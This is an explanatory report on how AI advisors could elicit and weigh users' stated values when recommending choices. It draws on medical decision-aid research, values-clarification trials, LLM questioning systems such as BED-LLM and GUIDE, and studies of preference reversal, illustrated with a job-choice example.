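# How AI Advisors Should Turn Users' Stated Values into Recommendations

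## What it takes to give advice based on someone's values

People often ask for advice on choices where the right answer depends on what they care about as well as on the facts. Doctors, careers counsellors and financial advisers have long given such advice, and AI assistants such as ChatGPT now give it too. The adviser has to find out what matters to the person, judge how far to rely on what they say, decide how much each consideration counts, compare the options, and choose whether to recommend one, ask a question or lay out the tradeoff. Medicine has about four decades of research on these steps, mostly on tools that help patients choose between treatments. The experiments with AI assistants date mainly from 2025 and 2026.

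Suppose a woman has three job offers. A consultancy pays the most but expects long weeks and some travel. An insurance company pays less and offers regular hours, in an office an hour from her home. The town council pays the least, and the job is ten minutes' walk away. She describes the offers to an assistant, says that time with her family matters most to her and that money is tight, and asks which one to take.

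Her message leaves out most of what an advisor needs to answer it. "Family time" depends on a job's weekly hours, commute and nights away, and on whether she can leave at short notice when a child is ill, though she may mean something narrower, such as being home for dinner. "Matters most" ranks family time first but doesn't show how much salary she would give up for five more hours a week at home. "Money is tight" is even harder to interpret. It could mean that she would like to earn more, or that below a certain salary she cannot pay the rent, in which case the council job may be out of the question whatever its hours. The advisor also doesn't know how long the consultants really work, whether the council would raise its offer, or whether she could stay where she is. Any recommendation depends on answers to these questions, which the advisor has to guess if it does not ask her.

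### Values, attributes and weights

Researchers use terms in this subject loosely. Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021) make this complaint in *Clarifying Values* about their own field, decision support for patients. In this report, a *value* is something that matters to a person in a decision, such as time with family or avoiding side effects. Witteman and colleagues use the term about as broadly, to include a patient's feelings about one feature of a treatment as well as goals, worldviews and religious commitments. *Values clarification* is any procedure that helps a person work out what matters to them in a particular decision.

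An *attribute* is a describable or measurable feature on which the options differ, such as weekly hours. In *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, Keeney and Gregory (2005) point out that attributes clarify what an objective means and measure what each option would deliver, but that people usually give too little thought to choosing them. An advisor who measures family time in weekly hours has already interpreted the woman's words, and counting evenings at home instead could favour a different job. Some values are not about attributes. *Clarifying values* (2013), an earlier review by a team led by Angela Fagerlin and Michael Pignone, allows that people may judge an option as a whole, or care about the setting of the decision, such as what a partner would like them to choose.

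A *weight* is a number for how much a given difference on one attribute counts against differences on the others, so it depends on the size of that difference. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, has analysts consider both how important each criterion is and how far apart the best and worst options are on it. If the three employers had asked for nearly the same hours but offered salaries £15,000 apart, hours should have counted for little in this choice, even if family remained the most important thing in the woman's life.

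Knowing that something is important to a person doesn't tell an advisor how much weight to give it, and a rating of its importance may not either. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* (2017) surveyed about 800 patients in family practices on how much various things would matter to them in care at the end of life. The median rating was 10 out of 10 both for living as long as possible and for being as comfortable as possible. Those two aims can conflict in serious illness, and a doctor can't use these ratings to choose between them. The paper concludes that patients do not recognise the *tradeoff*, meaning what they must give up of one good thing to get more of another. The form of the question may be partly responsible, since people can rate items one at a time without giving anything up.

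Preferences and goals are also easy to confuse with values. A *preference* is how desirable or acceptable a person finds an option, alone or compared with others, as in "I would rather work for the insurer than the consultancy." A *goal* is a specific outcome a person wants, such as collecting a daughter from school twice a week. *Precision medicine for older adults with multimorbidity* (2026) describes values as the reasons behind goals, so a patient who values connectedness may have the goal of attending a family event. Staff in the programme reported in *Outcome Goals and Health Care Preferences of Older Adults* (2021) began with values because these tend to stay stable while goals shift with life and health. They asked patients what happens on a good day before helping them name up to three goals concrete enough to guide treatment.

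### Decisions that facts settle and decisions that values settle

Not every request for advice requires working from the user's values. Doctors can diagnose a broken hip reliably, and nearly everyone agrees on surgical repair, according to *Preference-sensitive care*, a brief from the Dartmouth Atlas Project, which maps regional differences in American medicine. Similarly, a buyer's values hardly matter in a choice between two shops that sell the same washing machine, with the same delivery and guarantee, at different prices.

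The choice of surgery for early breast cancer, by contrast, is a *preference-sensitive decision*, one whose best option depends on what the person values even when the facts are agreed. Clinical trials have found about the same survival whether a surgeon removes the whole breast (mastectomy) or only the tumour and some tissue around it (lumpectomy). A woman who chooses mastectomy loses the breast and may face reconstructive surgery. If she chooses lumpectomy, she keeps it but may need radiation or chemotherapy and lives with the risk that the cancer will return in the same place. Two women who accept all these facts can reasonably choose differently. Choosing among the three job offers is also a preference-sensitive decision. *Shared decision making for prostate cancer screening* (2012) describes a video for men considering screening in which two characters, Joe and Frank, reach opposite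 decisions from the same facts.

Many cases fall between these extremes. Elwyn, Frosch and Rollnick (2009), in *Dual equipoise shared decision making*, imagine an overweight lorry driver with newly diagnosed diabetes who smokes and likes a beer with his friends. His doctor thinks the evidence clearly supports changing his habits, but the driver has other priorities. Elwyn and colleagues reserve tools that help people deliberate for cases where professional and patient both accept that more than one option is reasonable. They would instead support the driver in changing his behaviour, which can include making recommendations. The Institute of Medicine's *Shared Decision-Making Strategies for Best Care* questions whether the line can be drawn so clearly. It accepts that nearly everyone would agree on a few decisions, such as whether to set a broken arm, but proposes that clinicians inform patients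 and honour their informed choices in every decision that affects health, money or quality of life.

The Institute's position is the safer default for an advisor, but the advisor still has to use judgment. "It depends on what matters to you" is a useless reply to someone with a broken hip. The opposite mistake, answering a question of values as if it were a question of fact, is harder to notice because an expert who makes it usually sounds well informed.

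### Why medicine developed decision aids

American surgeons seem to have made that opposite mistake on a large scale. The Dartmouth Atlas Project found that in 1992–93, 48% of older women with early breast cancer around Elyria, Ohio, had breast-sparing surgery, compared with 23% in nearby Cleveland, less than 12% in Columbus and about 1% in Rapid City, South Dakota. Women's wishes are unlikely to vary that much from town to town. A reporter who went to Rapid City found that one surgeon performed nearly all of the region's breast cancer operations, strongly favoured mastectomy and did not offer his patients breast-sparing surgery.

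Prostate surgery showed the same pattern. *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation* (2017) recounts that in the early 1980s, rates of surgery for enlarged prostates depended on the theories of local urologists, and patients mostly went along with them. Later studies found that the operation eased urination but caused incontinence and sexual problems far more often than doctors had realised. Each patient should have decided how to weigh those outcomes, but the urologists had been deciding based on their own values.

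In 1982, a US presidential commission introduced the term "shared decision making" for a process in which clinician and patient decide together. When the commission asked doctors what informed consent meant, only 9% mentioned the patient making a choice or stating a preference. Later in the decade, a team at Dartmouth Medical School built a computer program for men with enlarged prostates. According to *A Review of Features in Internet Consumer Health Decision-support Tools* (2002), the user entered his age, symptom severity and general health, and the program used stored outcome data to show him his own chances of each result.

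This was an early *patient decision aid*. Such aids are now leaflets, videos or websites that state the decision, set out the options with their benefits and harms, and help patients work out which of these matter most. They prepare patients to decide with a clinician, but they do not replace the consultation or advise people to choose one option over another (Volk, Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues, 2013, *Ten years of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration*).

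The decision aids changed what people chose. After clinics in Denver and Seattle introduced one for enlarged prostates in the early 1990s, the rate of prostate surgery among their members fell by 40%, according to the Dartmouth Atlas Project, while the rate at a comparison site in Tacoma did not change. Less surgery does not by itself prove that choices matched patients' values better. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a Cochrane review of 209 randomised trials with 107,698 people, provides better evidence. In the 21 studies that measured *values congruence*, the degree to which the option chosen matches the values the person stated, people with a decision aid were 1.75 times as likely as people with usual care to make an informed choice that fitted their values. The reviewers rated this evidence as moderate certainty. They were more certain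 that the aids improve knowledge, by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, and they found no difference in later regret.

Decision aids can move patients towards surgery as well as away from it, and by 2003 hundreds were in circulation or in development. *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration* (Stacey and Volk, 2021) describes how researchers who worried that some aids would present biased information founded IPDAS that year to set criteria. IPDAS asks developers to present options in a balanced way, base their claims on current evidence, communicate probabilities clearly, help patients clarify their values, write for people with limited health literacy and disclose conflicts of interest. Washington State began to certify aids against the standards in 2016 and gives clinicians who use a certified aid extra legal protection. *Updated International Patient Decision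 Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)* (Volk, Lewis and colleagues, June 2026) presents the current version, which came out of two rounds of voting by 202 people from 26 countries. It has seven criteria that a tool must meet to count as a decision aid, ten that the panel considers necessary to reduce biased decisions, and 54 that might improve quality further.

### From the decision aid to the chat assistant

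A chat assistant runs on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous amount of text and writes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The model works from a *prompt*, which contains the user's message, usually the earlier conversation, and often standing instructions from the company that runs the service. Developers also have people compare or score sample replies, then adjust the model to produce more replies like those rated highly. These ratings are a rough guide to good advice, since raters seldom learn how a decision turned out.

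Many of the IPDAS standards would help the woman with three job offers. She would benefit from a clear statement of the decision, an even-handed account of each offer and some help working out what she means by family time. But a chat lacks a decision aid's fixed options and vetted evidence. The developers of an aid choose which treatments to include and check the research before any patient sees the result, and outsiders can then check the finished text against the standards. In a chat, the user supplies the options and may leave out a good one. The facts come from her description and from whatever the model learned in training or can look up. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026), a review of legal and ethical problems, warns that a chatbot's answers may change with the wording of the prompt or with an update to the model. It adds that a reply can be accurate in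 every statement and still steer a patient through its framing or by omitting an alternative.

Decision aids also don't recommend an option, and they leave the rest of the decision to a conversation with a professional. But the woman has asked outright which job to take, and she may act on the reply without talking to anyone else.

The chat also has advantages. An assistant can take up any decision a user describes, whereas nobody will ever publish a decision aid for these three jobs. The assistant can ask what she meant and bring up things she has not mentioned. Raising what she has left out may matter a good deal. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite a warning that people often choose badly because they pursue objectives they would not consider the most critical on reflection.

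Some developers are combining the two forms. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (2026) describes a tool for a chronic joint disease of childhood. Its designers used studies of what families consider to decide in advance which preferences to collect. A language model then turns the patient's preferences and clinical data into at most two drug treatment plans, which is closer to a recommendation than a traditional aid would come. It is still unclear whether such tools lead to better decisions. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (2026) finds grounds only for "cautious interest", citing a review of 39 publications that were too varied to yield a combined estimate. The Cochrane result comes overwhelmingly from tools with prepared content, so it doesn't necessarily apply to a system that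 composes a new answer each time.

An assistant that gives advice based on a user's stated values can fail in two opposite ways. It may barely take those values into account, so that a user who puts family first and a user who puts salary first receive the same recommendation. Or it may change its advice more than the user's words justify, which is *overfitting to stated values*. For example, it might recommend a council job to a woman because she said "family matters most", even though the salary would not cover her rent.

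## Methods for finding out what matters to a person

The woman with three job offers has said that family time and money matter to her, but not how much of one she would give up for the other. Health researchers have developed many ways to find this out. Witteman and colleagues list 13 *explicit* methods of values clarification, in which people interact with something or someone, for example by filling in a worksheet, moving a slider on a website or having a conversation to work out what they value. *Implicit* methods require no interaction. One example is a leaflet that describes recovery from an operation vividly enough for patients to imagine it.

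The main explicit methods differ in what they ask people to do and in what the answers give an advisor to work with.

| Method | What the person does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Scores each attribute separately: "How important are short hours to you, from 0 to 10?" | A score for each attribute |
| Ranking | Puts the attributes in order: "Which matters most, which comes next?" | An order without distances |
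| Allocating points | Divides a fixed budget: "Share out 100 points among salary, hours and commute." | Relative importance in numbers |
| Pros and cons | Lists the advantages and drawbacks of each option, or marks those that matter | A list, sometimes with ratings |
| Best–worst scaling | Picks the most and the least important item from one small set after another | Relative importance, worked out from the picks |
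| Analytic hierarchy process | Compares attributes two at a time: "Do hours matter more than salary, and by how much?" | Weights, calculated from the comparisons |
| Discrete choice | Chooses repeatedly between made-up options: "£42,000 for 50 hours a week, or £34,000 for 38?" | Weights, estimated from the pattern of choices |
| Adaptive conjoint analysis | Says how strongly they prefer one made-up option to another, while software picks each pair in light of earlier answers | Weights, estimated from the answers |
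| Time tradeoff | States how many years of life they would give up to avoid a state of health | A value for that state of health |
| Standard gamble | Chooses between a state of health and a gamble on full health or immediate death | A value for that state of health |
| Multicriteria decision analysis | Rates or weights attributes, and a calculation compares the options with the answers | A measure of how well each option fits |
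| Open discussion | Talks about what matters, with or without a list of topics | A description in the person's own words |

### Asking about attributes or about whole options

Rating scales take the least effort, but the woman can give salary, hours and commute 10 out of 10 each, as many patients did in the survey on end-of-life care. Ratings also don't always predict what care people later choose, according to *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024). Ranking forces her to put one thing first, but it doesn't show whether the second is close behind, and people tend to order the middle of a long list less reliably than the top and bottom.

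Dividing points among attributes shows how much more one matters to a user than another. If a user choosing between jobs gives 50 points to hours, 40 to salary and 10 to the commute, an advisor can treat these numbers as weights, provided the user knew how much the jobs differed on each attribute when dividing the points. Best–worst scaling and the analytic hierarchy process break the task into smaller, easier judgements. If users compare every attribute with every other, though, the number of judgements grows quickly, from three for three attributes to 45 for ten. A list of pros and cons makes it easier to mention drawbacks that a questionnaire would miss, but it gives no weights unless the user also rates each entry.

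Discrete choice methods infer what matters to a person from the options they choose, without asking how important anything is. Suppose a user prefers £34,000 for a 38-hour week to £42,000 for a 50-hour week. She has given up £8,000 a year to work 12 fewer hours a week, so a weekly hour at home is worth at least £667 a year to her. If she would take the longer week for £48,000, the same 12 hours are worth less than £14,000, or £1,167 each. If every hour counts the same, five extra hours at home each week are worth between about £3,300 and £5,800 a year to her. Real discrete choice experiments vary several attributes at once and estimate the weights statistically.

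Adaptive conjoint analysis also works with whole options, but the software uses a person's earlier answers to choose pairs she should value almost equally, so that she has to make fewer comparisons. Yılmaz and colleagues showed people 12 pairs of lung cancer treatments. In one pair, the first treatment had several severe side effects and a high certainty of success, and the second had almost no side effects and a low certainty of success. People answered on a nine-point scale, from extremely preferring the left treatment to extremely preferring the right. The team expected people to rely more on overall impressions when comparing pairs than when rating or ranking, which might suit those who find it hard to analyse attributes one by one.

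Van Til, Peay and colleagues describe a simpler related method, the *threshold technique*, in *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification*, a 2026 review for the health economics society ISPOR. The questioner adjusts one attribute of an option step by step until the person switches their choice. A chat assistant could do this in ordinary conversation by asking whether she would still take the council job if the insurer paid £3,000 more than it does, then £6,000 more.

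The time tradeoff and the standard gamble are methods for putting a number on a state of health. In the time tradeoff, someone who would give up two of ten remaining years to be free of chronic pain values life with that pain at 8/10, or 0.8, of full health. In the standard gamble, someone who is indifferent between living with the pain and taking a 90% chance of full health with a 10% chance of immediate death values the same life at 0.9. The numbers can differ because answers to the gamble also depend on how people feel about risk. Neither question suits a conversation about jobs, but an advisor can use the same idea for salary and hours by asking how much of one a person would give up for the other.

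In multicriteria decision analysis, the person rates or weights the attributes, and a calculation then combines the answers with the facts about the options. Most of the other methods lack this calculation. Witteman and colleagues class a set of sliders as a rating scale, or as multicriteria decision analysis if the tool then uses the answers to show which option fits best.

### What trials of the methods found

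Witteman and colleagues searched for randomised trials of explicit methods and found 33 articles covering 43 methods. Most of the trials compared an explicit method with an implicit one or with none. Eleven trials measured the share of people whose choice went against their stated values. Explicit methods reduced that share by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6). At that rate, about 25 people would have to use an explicit method for one more of them to choose in line with their values.

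Fourteen trials had complete data on *decisional conflict*, a questionnaire measure of how uncertain and uncomfortable people feel about a decision. Decisional conflict fell by 0.20 standard deviations, a small effect, and results varied considerably between trials. No type of method reduced it significantly more than the others.

Multicriteria decision analysis aligned people's choices with their values better than the other methods did. Experiments that Witteman's team published in 2020 show this pattern within a single decision, in which adults imagined that they had colon cancer and chose between two operations. Rating scales and lists of pros and cons made people feel less conflicted but did not make their choices match their values any better. Allocating points and multicriteria decision analysis made people feel less conflicted and also improved the match.

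Part of this advantage may be built into the measure, because multicriteria decision analysis shows people which option fits their answers, and values congruence then measures whether they chose such an option. Witteman and colleagues acknowledge this similarity. They also caution that a tool with preset attributes may not let users add their own. A patient who follows such a tool's suggestion can count as having chosen in line with her values even if the tool left out what she cared about most. Van Til and colleagues found that people could add attributes in only three of the 50 studies they reviewed.

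Forcing people to face tradeoffs did not significantly improve congruence or reduce decisional conflict. This is surprising, since a person who has never considered what she would give up seems poorly prepared to choose. But the congruence result comes from sorting 11 trials into groups after the fact, and the trials also differed in other ways, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit.

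Witteman and colleagues give several other reasons for caution. The trials measured different outcomes, or the same outcome in different ways, and methods that share a label may work quite differently. Some trials didn't test participants' knowledge, so some people may have made choices that matched values they formed without understanding the options. Hypothetical decisions by fairly similar groups of people heavily influenced the main results, although a separate check showed no difference between hypothetical and real decisions.

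### Open discussion and the chat assistant

A chat assistant that asks users what matters to them and listens to the answer is using open discussion. Witteman and colleagues include five trials of this method and conclude that they "did not demonstrate strong results." In the largest, with 894 women who had heavy periods, discussion led to less use of a more invasive treatment, higher satisfaction and lower costs, whereas information alone did not change the women's choices. Other trials were less encouraging. Among 99 people with advanced gastrointestinal cancer, discussion improved communication about future care, but it increased distress and did not reduce decisional conflict. Among 700 women with a family history of breast or ovarian cancer, it made the drawbacks of genetic testing seem more important and the benefits less important, but just as many women intended to take the test.

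Discussion's poor results partly reflect what these trials measured. The review's summaries give no values congruence result for any of the five trials, so we can't tell from them whether discussion leads people to options that fit their values better or worse than a structured exercise would. Some researchers argue that an unhurried, high-quality conversation with a professional is best for at least some patients, especially when many different things matter. Witteman and colleagues respond that the trials suggest such conversations are hard to achieve.

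A chat assistant is less short of time than a doctor, but talking alone may not be enough to get from "family matters most" to a good choice of job. The evidence points towards combining methods. The woman could first describe her situation in her own words, which might reveal that she needs to leave at short notice when a child is ill. The assistant could then ask her to choose between two made-up jobs and show her how each real offer fits her answers. In the few trials that compared explicit methods with one another, showing people how the options fitted their values led to somewhat better results, and people preferred it. Nobody has established that the combination works in a chat, but it would make up for the main weakness of each method, since a free conversation doesn't measure how much each attribute matters to her and a questionnaire can omit an attribute.

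### What later reviews add

In the ISPOR review, van Til and colleagues are less optimistic about structured methods. They looked only at methods that produce numbers, and included studies of how developers designed and piloted them as well as studies of their effects. Adaptive conjoint analysis was the most common method, used in 16 of the 50 studies. The tools took users from under 3 minutes to over 30. Users generally liked them, though some struggled with complicated tasks or misread the results. Only 23 studies examined effects on decisions. The reviewers call that evidence "sparse and mixed" and found no method proven best.

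Van Til and colleagues also disagree with Witteman and colleagues about whether people choose more in line with their values when a tool shows them more about their own preferences. The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Witteman and colleagues pooled randomised trials, while van Til and colleagues considered the studies too varied to pool and did not grade their quality. Even in Witteman and colleagues' pooled analysis, methods that showed people what their values implied were not significantly better. The evidence for these methods came from direct comparisons and from multicriteria decision analysis coming out ahead. Showing people how the options fit their answers is still reasonable, but only weakly supported.

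Whether a values exercise appears to help can depend on the outcome measured. Yılmaz and colleagues asked 282 people who had had a cancer other than lung cancer to imagine choosing between surgery and precisely targeted radiotherapy for an early lung tumour. Before choosing, one group completed an adaptive conjoint analysis, another ranked six attributes, and a third did neither exercise. The groups did not differ significantly in decisional conflict or in how clear they felt about their values. However, people who completed the conjoint analysis made choices that matched their values more often than people who did no exercise. This result needs confirming, because the researchers devised the measure of matching after collecting the data, and they inferred values from the conjoint answers in one group but from a ranking in the others. Ranking was associated with greater clarity about values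 among older participants and less among younger ones.

*Values Clarification Methods in Decision Support Tools for Lung Cancer Screening* (Crossnohere, Negash and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 tools for people considering a scan. Of these, 13 used explicit methods to clarify values, 13 used implicit ones and six used none. Only one of the explicit methods was based on theory. In nine randomised trials, people who used a tool had about twice the odds of being screened. That increase came mainly from tools with explicit values clarification and tools with none, so values clarification can't explain it.

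The latest Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, found that people who used a decision aid were more sure of their values than people with usual care, by about 8 points on a 100-point scale across 55 studies. They were also 28% less likely to leave the decision to the clinician. Using an aid during a consultation added only a minute and a half. Decision aids also supply information, so these results don't show how much values clarification contributes. Witteman and colleagues pooled trials that isolate that contribution better, and estimated it at a few percentage points.

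### How language models choose questions

A developer can instruct a language model to ask clarifying questions. The first question is often sensible, but *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) argues that models often fail to adapt later questions to the user's earlier answers. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o-mini was trying to guess a famous person and still listed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks as possibilities after being told that the person was a man.

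A more systematic approach starts from a *probability distribution* over what the user might want, meaning a list of possibilities with a probability for each. After every answer, the system raises the probability of the possibilities that made the answer likely and lowers the rest. It then picks the question with the highest *expected information gain*, the amount by which the answer should narrow the distribution on average. Choudhury and colleagues calculate this as

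expected information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the user's values were known

The second term removes questions whose answers are unpredictable but irrelevant. Suppose an assistant thinks it equally likely that the woman would give up as much as £8,000 for five more hours a week at home, or £2,000 at most. The assistant could ask whether she would accept £5,000 less for those hours. If she has a 90% chance of saying yes in the first case and a 90% chance of saying no in the second, her answer is equally likely to be yes or no beforehand, which is one *bit* of uncertainty. Knowing which case applied would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty about her answer, so the question's expected gain is 0.53 bits. A "yes" would raise the probability of the first case from 50% to 90%. Whether she enjoys a busy office is also unpredictable, but asking about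 it would gain nothing if she is equally likely to enjoy one in either case.

#### BED-LLM

BED-LLM (August 2025) applies this calculation in a loop. Choudhury and colleagues developed it on the game of 20 Questions, in which a player asks yes-or-no questions to identify an unknown target.

1. A language model lists varied possibilities that fit the answers so far. The system checks each one against every earlier answer, discards those that clash and treats the rest as equally likely.
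2. The model proposes a set of candidate questions, 15 in the game.
3. For each question, the system uses the model's probabilities for each answer, under each possibility, to calculate the expected information gain.
4. The system asks the question with the highest gain.
5. It adds the answer to the record and starts again.

In one of the paper's examples, the system is trying to identify a man born in the twentieth century. Asking whether he is European would gain 0.80, because about half the candidates are and the answer is clear for each. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal would gain only 0.01, because the answer would be nearly as uncertain even if the system knew who he was.

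Across six models and three sets of 100 targets, BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37 percentage points over simply prompting the model to ask questions. GPT-4o's rate rose from 45% to 93% for animals and from 45% to 86% for celebrities. Both the filtering and the calculation mattered. GPT-4o identified only 25% of the animals when the system kept possibilities that contradicted earlier answers, and 70% when the model judged for itself which question was most informative. The method is slow. One model took about two and a half hours to play 100 animal games, compared with 26 minutes with simple prompting. All the models tested are now old, and newer ones may need less help.

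Choudhury and colleagues also tested the method on preferences, which are harder to identify than animals. They took the film ratings of 200 real people and had a model summarise each person's taste in a paragraph. Another model used this paragraph to play the user, answering five multiple-choice questions and then scoring ten recommended films from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those from simple prompting, though simple prompting was more competitive here than in the game. Choosing questions only because their answers were uncertain brought no improvement, since such questions can be irrelevant. For example, people's answers to a question about ice cream vary widely but reveal nothing about their taste in films.

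#### GUIDE

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, September 2026) applies the same principle to choosing an investment portfolio. It estimates the weight the user gives each value and keeps that estimate outside the language model, which it uses mainly to word questions and interpret replies. It links each value, such as avoiding risk, to measurable attributes of a portfolio, such as volatility. It then scores a portfolio by multiplying how well the portfolio serves each value by that value's weight and adding up the results.

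GUIDE starts with 200 different guesses at the full set of weights. For at least the first two turns, it asks questions to find out which values are relevant. It then uses a survey of American investors to shift the guesses towards what people like the user tend to want. A developer has to approve the patterns taken from the survey before GUIDE uses them.

After that, GUIDE picks from several kinds of question on each turn. It can ask the user to choose between two portfolios, say which of two values matters more, or confirm a rule such as "nothing above 40% risk." It can also use a remark in the user's own words as evidence about the weights. Fixed rules exclude portfolios altogether, as the woman's rent might exclude the council job.

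Each answer makes some of the 200 guesses more probable and others less so, but eliminates none. If a guess scores one portfolio 0.2 higher than another, GUIDE assigns about a 60% chance that the user would choose the higher-scoring one, so a single inconsistent answer does little harm. GUIDE selects the questions it expects to most reduce uncertainty about the ranking of the portfolios, because the weights don't need to be more precise once every plausible set gives the same ranking. It stops when the ranking has been stable for several turns and the leading portfolio stays first after a few questions chosen to challenge it. These conditions don't determine whether another question is worth the user's time.

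Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five imaginary investors, including an aggressive young one and a cautious retiree, with 50 simulated conversations each. They measured *regret*, here the gap between the recommended portfolio and the best of 75, judged by the investor's hidden weights. The first three columns below show complete systems. The fourth shows a version of GUIDE that, after discovering the relevant values, asks only for choices between two portfolios.

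| Turn | OPEN (earlier system) | PEBOL (earlier system) | GUIDE | GUIDE, portfolio choices only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.678 | 0.651 | 0.278 | 0.279 |
| 5 | 0.560 | 0.461 | 0.038 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 0.457 | 0.392 | 0.071 | 0.026 |
| 15 | 0.455 | 0.348 | 0.081 | 0.027 |

GUIDE performed much better than the two earlier systems, but its advice got worse after about five questions. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that late questions of a different type disrupted an estimate that was already good. The version limited to portfolio choices avoided most of this decline. Varying the type of question seems to help at the start of a conversation, but continuing to ask questions may undo some of the improvement.

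The results also suggest that discovering the relevant values matters more than refining their weights. Adding the survey data without the discovery phase barely changed regret at the first turn (0.444, compared with 0.442 with neither). Adding both reduced it to 0.279. No version had discovery without the survey data, so the two may work only in combination.

GUIDE's advantage over simply prompting a current model was less consistent. It reached its lowest regret sooner than GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.7 for two of the five investors and was roughly competitive with them for the other three.

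#### Training a model to ask

Another approach is to train a model to ask general questions before specific ones. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) start with a complete description of someone's taste in films. They remove one detail at a time, from the most specific to the most general, and have a model write a question that would recover each detail. They then train a smaller model on the reverse sequence, so it learns to ask about genres before directors. For the woman with three offers, the equivalent would be asking what she wants from a job before asking about nights away.

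### How far simulated users can stand in for people

In all three projects, a language model played the user. Simulation lets researchers run hundreds of conversations and compare the recommendation with a known right answer, which they don't have for a real person. It can therefore expose a method that fails even under favourable conditions. BED-LLM's benefit persisted when different models asked and answered the questions, so it doesn't depend on a user who shares the questioner's habits.

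Simulated users are also easier to advise than people. GUIDE's investors have fixed weights that combine by simple addition, much as GUIDE assumes. The simulated film fans in the test by Montazeralghaem and colleagues answer from a written profile and say "I don't know" when it has no answer. None of these users gets bored or forms a preference during the conversation. Low regret in these tests shows that a system can recover existing preferences in a form it can represent, but not that its questions would help someone who has yet to form a preference, which is the purpose of values clarification. Tiwari and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

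People's answers also depend on how they are asked. In the trials that Witteman and colleagues reviewed, different methods produced different relative importance for the same attributes. A person may give one set of priorities on a rating scale and another when choosing between whole options, so there may be no single correct pattern to find, as there is for a simulated investor with fixed weights.

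## How far a stated value can be relied on

An advisor who asks good questions still has to decide how far to trust the answers. Experiments since the late 1960s suggest that people often have no figure for how much of one thing they would trade for another until someone asks, and that the form of the question then affects their answer. The woman with three job offers, for example, may not already know how much salary an hour with her family is worth to her. If she doesn't, there is no existing figure for better questions to bring out more exactly.

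### Preferences that people build while answering

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, contrasts three views of what happens when people report a preference. The preference may already exist, like a body temperature, and people report it with some error. They may know it directly, as they know the multiplication table. Or they may construct it while answering. Slovic argues that the experiments best fit the third view, at least for options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, careers, homes and surgical treatments.

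According to one view, people use whatever shortcuts make a hard choice manageable. They might choose the option that does best on the most important attribute, start from a number in the question and adjust it, or ignore features that the options share. Different questions encourage different shortcuts, so the same person can express different preferences on the same day. Simon (2008) notes that people also change their preferences as they decide.

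The 2013 review *Clarifying values* describes men with early-stage prostate cancer who used a decision aid. Within several hours, almost all of them changed which attributes they said were affecting their decision, although they had already talked to a urologist and a radiation oncologist. Some may have changed their answers because they learned something from the aid, but an advisor who relied on their first answers would still soon have had an outdated list of what mattered to them.

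The woman may still care about her family. People's broad values usually take years to change, and she would probably put family first again next month. But she may be making up on the spot how much weight family gets, meaning how much salary she would exchange for a given number of hours at home.

### Choosing an option and putting a price on it

The classic evidence comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic's (1971) *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. In one experiment, 173 students saw pairs of imaginary bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and about an hour later they named the lowest price at which they would sell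 each bet.

Of the students, 127 (73%) asked a higher price for the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Anyone who prefers the safer bet should ask a higher price for it. Their answers show a *preference reversal*, in which two ways of asking about preferences produce opposite rankings when they should produce the same one.

The students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them, so indifference between the bets doesn't explain the reversals. Carelessness would have produced mistakes in both directions, but 83% of the students never made the opposite reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it down enough for the odds, while people choosing between two bets have no such starting number.

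Real money and careful instruction reduced the effect but did not remove it. In another experiment, 14 students played the bets for cash. The experimenter explained the rules at length, presented everything three times and reminded the students of their earlier answers before they gave their final ones. When they had chosen the safer bet, they still put a higher price on the riskier one 56% of the time, compared with 83% in the first experiment. Lichtenstein and Slovic later repeated the test on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. For one typical pair of bets, 87% of the gamblers who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

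Economists were sceptical of the finding. Slovic recounts that in 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments designed to discredit it, with controls for 13 possible flaws, and the reversals persisted. Other economists finally eliminated them in experimental markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, got feedback and faced harsh penalties for inconsistency. Someone choosing a job has none of these aids. She makes such a choice every few years at most and never finds out how the jobs she turned down would have gone.

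Reversals don't depend on risk either. In an experiment by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, people chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years 74% of the time. But when they stated the smallest immediate payment they would accept instead of each, they priced the later payment higher 75% of the time. Slovic explains this by *compatibility*, meaning that an attribute counts for more when the answer is in the same units, as dollar amounts do when people answer in dollars. When some of the prizes in a set of gambles were cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of cash, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

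An advisor could easily cause the same problem by asking the woman how much extra salary would make up for five fewer hours at home. Her answer may give salary more weight than she would give it when choosing between two jobs.

### When the most important attribute counts for more

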